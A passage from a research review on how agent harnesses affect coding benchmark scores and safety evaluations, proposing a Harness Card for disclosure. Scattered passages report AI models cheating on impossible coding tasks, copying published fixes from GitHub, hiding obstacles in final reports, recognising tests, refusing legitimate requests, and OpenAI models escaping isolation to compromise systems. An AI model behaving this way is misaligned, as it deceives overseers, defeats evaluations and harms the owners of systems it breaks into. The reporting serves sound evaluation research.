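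Developers are nonetheless training models on a variety of harnesses, hoping they will generalise better. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of records from harnesses such as OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Laguna's developers deliberately kept each harness's oddities, including its reminders and its way of shortening the conversation, and report that the model generalised better in internal tests. GLM-5's developers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in both Terminus 2 and Claude Code to check that the model's ability carried over, and found consistent results.

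Other researchers accept that a model's performance depends on the harness and train the model for the harnesses it will use. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reinforcement learning inside unmodified harnesses. Its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. All three harnesses were used in training, so these results don't show how performance would change in a harness that wasn't.

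*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) goes further and changes the harness while the model is learning. A second model looks for recurring problems in the agent's runs and proposes new tools and hooks. With a small 9-billion-parameter model, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Because the resulting model and harness are matched to each other, the method is more useful to a company that ships both together than to someone who wants to use the model in their own harness.

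Specialised training can also fail to help once the harness is gone. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examines models that other researchers had fine-tuned for SWE-agent. These models beat the original model inside SWE-agent, but when they answered directly, without a harness, the 32-billion-parameter version did no better than the original. That version also scored higher without the harness (66.6) than with ten steps in it (39.6), and needed 75 steps to come close to 66.6. The 7-billion-parameter version, however, scored higher in the harness (24.5) than without it (5.9).

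### Harnesses tuned by a program

A program that rewrites a harness hundreds of times may fit it to the test tasks or to one model's quirks. Zheng and colleagues used Meta-Harness to tune GenericAgent, and the tuned version beat the original with all three of their models. But they tuned it on the test tasks, so the result doesn't show how it would do on new ones.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, prevent this by hiding the final test. They give a model a simple harness and ask it to improve the code. The model sees detailed results on one set of tasks and only an average score on a second set. It then submits one version, which the researchers score on a third set that it has never seen. They report the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

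**gain = (final score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)**

On Terminal-Bench, the starting harness scored 0.241. Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, achieved a gain of 0.29, which means its version of the harness scored about 0.46. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains were between 0.01 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from noise. So a strong model can find improvements that also work on new tasks from the same benchmark. But Ursekar and colleagues deliberately started from untuned harnesses, and a mature product has less room for improvement.

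Most of the submitted harnesses scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best average score the model got during its search. Some of the drop is probably because the best visible score was partly luck. The hidden tasks may also have been harder, and the researchers can't tell the two causes apart. Either way, a team that tunes a harness and publishes its best score from tuning will probably overstate the improvement.

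Each of their tasks used a single target model, so they didn't test whether the tuned harnesses would work with another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports such a test, in which a program developed a harness using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a set of 60 programming tasks. The improvements still helped when DeepSeek models ran in the harness on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging, but with only 60 tasks, a single run would need to show a gain of roughly 12 points to distinguish it from chance.

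Hand-written rules can carry over too. Lewis's rule for trimming old tool results helped three other models without retuning, probably because every model runs out of context in the same way.

### When the best harness depends on the model

Harness rankings don't carry over perfectly between models, so a developer can't assume that the best harness for one model will be the best for another. Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, relays the most extreme evidence of this, from a test of ten harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% depending on the harness, and the small model Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored between 15.2% and 36.0%. The rank correlation between the two models was −0.05, so knowing the best harness for one would be no help in choosing a harness for the other.

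The figure is second-hand, and with only ten harnesses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.6. The ranges of 29 and 21 points are much wider than the usual gaps between well-connected harnesses. If a few of the ten had a tool format that one of the models couldn't handle, that alone could change the harnesses' order substantially.

Harness rankings do change between models in better-documented tests, though usually by less. In *When Agents Fail*, four models attempted 45 SWE-bench tasks four times in each of four harnesses. Codex had the highest average with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while OpenCode had the highest with MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the harness with the highest pass rate on the hard tasks also changed from model to model.

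Ursekar and colleagues found that native harnesses can matter more for some developers' models than for others. In one task, each model had to build a working agent from an empty shell, once in its native harness and once in each of three shared ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra did clearly better in Codex, their native harness, than in any shared harness. For the Claude and Kimi models, the performance gap between the native harness and the best shared one was much smaller. Across all four tasks, the native harness beat OpenCode in 9 comparisons and lost in 11.

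Some rankings stay the same when the model or harness changes. Hermes Agent had the highest pass rate with all three models that Zheng and colleagues tested. The harnesses below it were less consistent. Nanobot, for example, trailed Hermes by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The three models that Li and colleagues tested also ranked in the same order in every harness setting.

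A harness can also reduce how much the choice of model affects which tasks get solved. In *Pairing Matters*, three lightweight models had 34 solved tasks in common in OpenCode and 33 in OpenHands, but only 7 in SWE-agent. Stronger models may also be easier to move between harnesses. Across Yao and colleagues' ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses in how often they earned most of the credit for a task (ρ = −0.73). But the correlation disappeared when only full credit counted (ρ = +0.16), so a strong model may still complete tasks more often in one harness than in another.

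### Robustness to rewritten code

Changing the harness can also change which model copes best with untidy code. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote the repositories without changing what the programs do. For example, they swapped the branches of a condition, renamed variables or added code that never runs. Each agent attempted every original task 20 times and each of its 20 rewritten versions once, for a total of about 17,000 runs across four models and two harnesses.

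| Drop in pass rate after rewriting (points) | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Average of four models, SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Average of four models, SWE-bench Pro | 1.9 | 3.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models in mini-SWE-agent and the least robust in OpenCode. Robustness also varied with the benchmark. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the experiment. In OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, it lost the least of the four models.

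Much of this reordering may be noise. Only 6 of the 16 drops were clearly above zero, and no model-harness pair had a clear drop on both benchmarks. Three tasks produced about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point loss, so a different selection of bugs could change the order again. The experiment is good evidence that a robustness score from one harness and benchmark is a poor guide to the score on another, but not that Qwen is fragile in OpenCode.

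The runs do show how harmless rewriting can mislead an agent. In one, Opus searched the repository for a word from the bug report and found several unused pieces of text that the researchers had planted. In another, MiniMax traced the strange code to the latest commit and undid that commit before fixing the bug. Rewriting usually made even successful runs more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, they cost 4% to 23% more, depending on the model and harness.

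## What a test of the default setup measures

Endor Labs' corrected security results cover GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each run in its native harness and in Cursor. Which model did better depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the product work as shipped? | 62.6% (Codex) | 78.2% (Claude Code) |
| How do the models compare in one shared harness? | 84.9% (Cursor) | 84.9% (Cursor) |
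| What can the model do in a setup that suits it? | At least 84.9% | At least 84.9% |

A company choosing between subscriptions to Codex and Claude Code needs the scores for the products as shipped, because its programmers will use the model and harness together, including any workarounds the developer added for the model's weaknesses.

A shared harness is better for someone who plans to put a model in their own software. It stops a developer from gaining points through a harness tuned to the benchmark, and other people can repeat the test. But it can still favour some models over others. GLM-4.7 got every tool call right in one product's format and none in another's, so it could have ranked near the top or at the bottom depending on which harness was chosen.

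Tuning the setup for each model, which researchers call elicitation, matters most in safety testing. Testing whether a model could break into a computer network with a poor harness gives false reassurance, because a determined attacker would build a better one. Even a tuned test only shows the least the model can do, since somebody may find a better setup later.

Using a score that answers one question to answer another leads to mistakes. Someone who saw only the native scores would infer a large gap between two models that tied in Cursor. A customer who saw only the Cursor scores would expect too much of Codex, and a safety researcher who tested GPT-5.5 only in Codex would underestimate the model by at least 22 points. A researcher could also overestimate a model by testing it in a tuned harness. On Terminal-Bench, where teams had tuned their harnesses for it, the best entry for Opus 4.6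 scored 24 points above the worst.

### More than one default

People often test a default setup to learn how the product performs as shipped, but a product can have more than one default. The Agent SDK's minimal default prompt leaves out Claude Code's security and safety instructions, according to Anthropic's documentation. The command `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code without an interactive session, includes them. A team could reasonably use either to automate a benchmark. If two teams chose different ones and only one team found that Claude wrote insecure code, the cause could be the prompt rather than the model.

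(Barbaste and colleagues found no order to refuse harmful requests in the copy of Claude Code's prompt they read. The safety instructions therefore probably concern how the agent works rather than which jobs it accepts.)

The SDK also loads CLAUDE.md files from the project and the user's home directory by default. A researcher whose personal file includes an instruction to run the tests after every edit could apply it to a whole benchmark without noticing. Claude Code has a full system prompt and a shorter one, and two models in the same release can have different default prompts. A setting selects the full prompt for any model.

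An experimenter who resumes a Claude Code session with a new system prompt may still be testing the old one. Claude Code records the system prompt at the start of a session and, by default, keeps using it when the user resumes the session, until it next compresses the conversation. The SDK's message stream also omits the reminders that Claude Code adds to the conversation. To find out what the model received, the experimenter has to log the requests sent to it.

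A benchmark may also use the default setup in a situation it wasn't made for. Anthropic wrote Claude Code's prompt for work that a person watches and steers, although it considers the prompt suitable for unattended coding jobs too. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, such as committing its changes, even though no user was there to answer.

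Sometimes evaluators have to change the product to get a meaningful score. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They therefore cut off all network access except the connection to the model, and disabled the web tools in Claude Code and Codex. This was the right choice for measuring how well agents fix bugs, but customers normally have those tools and can reasonably use them to look up a known fix.

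### When a habit belongs to the model

Calling a model cautious is fair if its caution persists across the prompts and harnesses people use with it. If the caution disappears when someone changes the prompt, the word describes the product rather than the model. Testing with no system prompt helps to tell the two apart, but an empty prompt is also a setup, and an unusual one, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves independently of any setup.

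By this standard, "hides obstacles" describes GPT-6.2 Astra better than it describes Codex, where OpenAI's added instructions substantially reduced the habit. Even for the model, the description is based on only two tests. A company that uses the model in another harness should run its own test, for example by removing a file that the agent needs and checking whether the agent disclosed the problem in its final report.

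Developers publish many claims of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These reports mix tests of models with tests of products. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested difficult requests without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. It also left out the production safeguards in the jailbreak tests, in which an attacker tries to talk the model into helping with something harmful. But it ran the tests for users under 18 with its protections for that age group switched on, so a homework app built on the model alone may not match those scores.

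In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. This was true of both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic later found that claude.ai's safety instructions also helped Claude Mythos 5.1. Some of the caution people notice on claude.ai therefore comes from the prompt. These were tests of a chat product, so they don't show how much Claude Code's prompt contributes.

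Anthropic gave models tools similar to those in Claude Code and programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, then counted how often the models found a way to cheat. A web page titled *Claude Code*, with notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| How often the model cheated (%) | No instruction | With instruction |
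|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |

Mythos Preview cheated least under both conditions, so it is reasonable to say that it cheats less than Opus 4.6. The size of the gap depends on the prompt: 7.5 points without the instruction and 17.5 with it. The test may also have been small, since every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, Mythos Preview cheated on only one fewer attempt than Sonnet without the instruction.

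Comparing two models in the same product can show how switching models changes that product's behaviour. On cybersecurity test cases for Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This is good evidence that switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 makes Claude Code more cautious about such requests, but it doesn't establish how cautious Sonnet 5 would be in OpenCode.

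OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra more realistically, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 Codex tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the simulation draws on so many real tasks, the result should predict behaviour inside OpenAI better than a few invented scenarios would. But OpenAI warns that Astra sometimes recognises that it is being tested, and other companies' work and permissions may differ.

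An incident in July 2026 shows why any such claim should state the setup. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of the company's research systems and some third-party systems. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, so the incident is strong evidence of what the models could do but weaker evidence of what a Codex customer should expect.

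### An average that hides opposite changes

A harness can have almost no effect on the average safety score and still change individual models' scores a great deal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared six models' direct answers on four safety benchmarks with their answers in three harnesses, across 60,112 scored responses. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. Two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by less than a point.

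The third harness, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. This harness splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Those two changes almost cancel out when averaged. The 0.5% figure includes only the harness's average effect, so it largely misses opposite changes like these.

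Much of the effect may come from how the harness altered the questions. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model were answering an open question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could change a score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats require different scoring methods.

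Coding harnesses don't usually split questions this way, and the experiment used short questions rather than coding tasks, so the sizes of the changes won't carry over. But it is a good argument against approving a harness because it is safe on average across models, since a company that uses one model needs the result for that model.

### What evaluators run

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR mostly uses two generic harnesses, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each step, Triframe makes extra model calls to give advice, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

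Some readers suspected that these harnesses made models look weaker than they are. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this with two models. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to see how often the native harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

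METR took sensible steps to test the native harnesses fairly. It read runs where they had done much worse and found that the scoring code had marked some correct answers wrong because of extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them. It also repeated the Claude Code test with four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. Still, both models are now several generations old, and METR thinks better prompting could have helped, for instance by discouraging the agents from giving up early.

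METR used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, the generic harnesses in which preliminary measurements suggested each model did better. The figures are therefore closer to an estimate of what each model can do than to a comparison under identical conditions. This choice also made the test harder for Claude Code and Codex, because each had to beat the generic harness that seemed to suit its model better.

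METR ran these tests in Inspect, open-source evaluation software created by the UK AI Security Institute. An add-on called inspect_swe runs Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect. Evaluators can therefore test a model in both a generic harness and its native one without building two systems.

Other evaluators put every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety uses Terminus 2 for the SWE-bench Pro scores on its dashboard because it considers a uniform setup fairer than each developer's own harness. This works well for comparing models that have only a command line, but GPT-5.4 nano scored 15 points higher in Codex, so the dashboard would be a poor guide to the model's performance in that product. SWE-bench's maintainers similarly run every model in one small agent for their "Bash Only" leaderboard. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomes a full set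 of current results that don't come from the AI companies.

The research group Epoch AI also recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, according to Zhang and colleagues. Epoch found that switching only the harness could change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It warns that even a standard harness's design may suit some models better than others.

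Dan and colleagues combine the two approaches in their main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran most Claude and GPT models in their native harnesses, and Gemini, Claude Haiku and the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent. They therefore report a score for each "system", meaning a model with a particular harness and reasoning effort. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex at high effort. These scores don't show that Kimi is the better model, because the two systems differ in harness and effort, and the gap is well within the margin of error. The separate comparison of harnesses doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only open-weight models.

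A few leaderboards hold the model fixed and rank the harnesses. For example, joelniklaus's *Harness Leaderboard* ranks harnesses for whichever model and reasoning effort the reader selects. This is more useful to someone who has already chosen a model.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark entry to include a Harness Card, a description of the harness in seven parts:

- **Execution:** where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time.
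- **Tools:** the available tools, their descriptions and how they report errors.
- **Context:** the size of the window, and how the harness shortens, retrieves and remembers information.
- **Scheduling:** the main loop and the rules for retrying.
- **Observability:** what the harness logs.
- **Verification:** how it checks outputs and detects problems.
- **Governance:** permissions, and the points at which a person has to approve an action.

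The card should let a reader who sees two different scores find out what else differed, without everyone having to use the same harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* proposes a fuller description that also covers changes made during a run, which would matter for an agent that gains new tools or instructions partway through.

A card would have helped in several of the cases so far. Two Claude Code cards, one from February 2026 and one from late March, would have shown that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, if they had included that setting. They would not have shown the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, because Anthropic's engineers believed the harness was keeping it. Since a card records what its author thinks the harness does, readers also need the exact version and, if possible, logs of what the model received. An outsider can't fill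 in everything on a card for Codex, because OpenAI's servers add a system message that isn't in its public code.

The card doesn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of experiment. One runs every model in the same disclosed harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only. The other tests at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, machines and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses should differ in something likely to affect performance, such as how they compress context or recover from errors.

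For a crossed experiment, they ask researchers to report how much scores vary across harnesses and across models, how often two models swap places, and a measure of the interaction:

**partial eta squared = interaction ÷ (interaction + error)**

Both terms are sums of squares, and error here means the variation between repeated runs. A value near 0 means the models respond to the harnesses in much the same way, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that small experiments tend to overestimate this number. The ranking can stay the same even when the value is high, for example if one model leads by 12 points in one harness and by 3 in the other.

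Zhang and colleagues also propose logging how often an agent recovers from an error within a few steps, how much of the relevant material is still in its context, and how long a correction takes to reach the agent. These measures could help explain why one harness did better, but nobody has shown that yet. They didn't calculate the measures for their own experiment.

Writing a card takes little work, but testing every model in every harness takes many runs, because each added harness has to be run with every model. *When Agents Fail* compared three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, which took 35,472 attempts. A fifth harness would add about 8,900. The results also go out of date quickly when developers release several versions of a harness a week.

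This is a good reason not to demand a full grid from every leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues ask for crossed experiments only where feasible. *When Agents Fail* tests two further models in only one harness each, running GPT-5.5 in Codex and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness as reference points outside the grid. These runs show how the complete systems perform, but not how much of the result comes from the model.

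### A test with 5,340 runs

Suppose a team tests Claude and GPT in Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, and runs each combination twice on the 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Liu and Han could score. That makes 2 models × 3 harnesses × 2 attempts × 445 tasks = 5,340 runs.

The team can answer all three questions with this one experiment. To compare the products, it can use the scores for Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. To compare the models under shared conditions, it can use their scores in any one harness. To estimate what each model can do, it can use the first run to choose the model's best harness and the second run to score the model in that harness. Taking each model's highest score across both runs instead would overstate what it can do.

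How small a difference could the team detect? If two reruns of the same agent disagree on 14% of tasks, each run contributes half of that variation, or 0.07. The standard error of one model's average score in one harness is then:

**√(0.07 ÷ (445 tasks × 2 runs)) = 0.9 percentage points**

A gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.25 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula multiplies this by 2.8, so the smallest true gap the team would detect 80% of the time is 3.5 points. An interaction involves four scores, which raises the threshold to 5 points.

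The table compares this design with three cheaper ones.

| Design | Runs | Detectable gap between two scores (points) | Detectable interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models, 3 harnesses, 2 runs, 445 tasks | 5,340 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 models, 2 harnesses, 1 run, 445 tasks | 1,780 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 models, 1 harness, 2 runs, 445 tasks | 1,780 | 3.5 | None |
| 2 models, 3 harnesses, 2 runs, 50 tasks | 600 | 10.5 | 15 |

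The full design would very probably have detected the 8-point deficit that Liu and Han found for Qwen in OpenCode. It would detect a 2-point advantage for a native harness, like the one they estimated for Opus 5.5 on the large set, only about a third of the time. Averaging across all three harnesses improves the precision enough to detect a 2-point difference between the models.

These thresholds apply to one comparison chosen in advance. Three harnesses allow three swaps, and a standard correction for testing all three raises the interaction threshold from 5 points to almost 6. The calculation also covers only these tasks, and a different set of bugs might suit the other model.

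The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. The strongest models already pass about 95% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness, which leaves little room for a gap. Harder tasks would leave more room, but they may make reruns less consistent. If reruns disagreed on 28% of tasks instead of 14%, the thresholds would rise to 5 points for a gap and 7 for an interaction.

The price depends mostly on the models. Splitting 5,340 runs equally between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 would cost about $8,300 at their per-run prices on the Ruby on Rails benchmark. The same number of runs would cost between $180 and $550 at what Zheng and colleagues paid for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks may be longer or shorter than the tasks those prices come from, but many research groups could afford the experiment. Dan and colleagues' harness comparison was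 slightly larger, with 5,778 runs. They used a third model instead of a second run, which gives more information about how models differ but less about how much results vary by chance.

A team limited to 1,780 runs can test two harnesses with one run each or one harness with two runs. Testing two harnesses can reveal a large interaction between model and harness, but the team would have to estimate chance variation from someone else's reruns. Testing one harness with two runs measures the gap between the models more precisely and shows how consistent each agent is, but it can't show whether the gap would hold with a different harness. This option therefore suits a team that has already chosen its harness.

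The 50-task design is too small to rank good harnesses, but it is a useful first check because it would catch a serious fault, such as the 52-point loss from Zheng and colleagues' crude adapter. It could also reveal a threefold difference in cost, which would matter more to many teams than 2 points on the benchmark.
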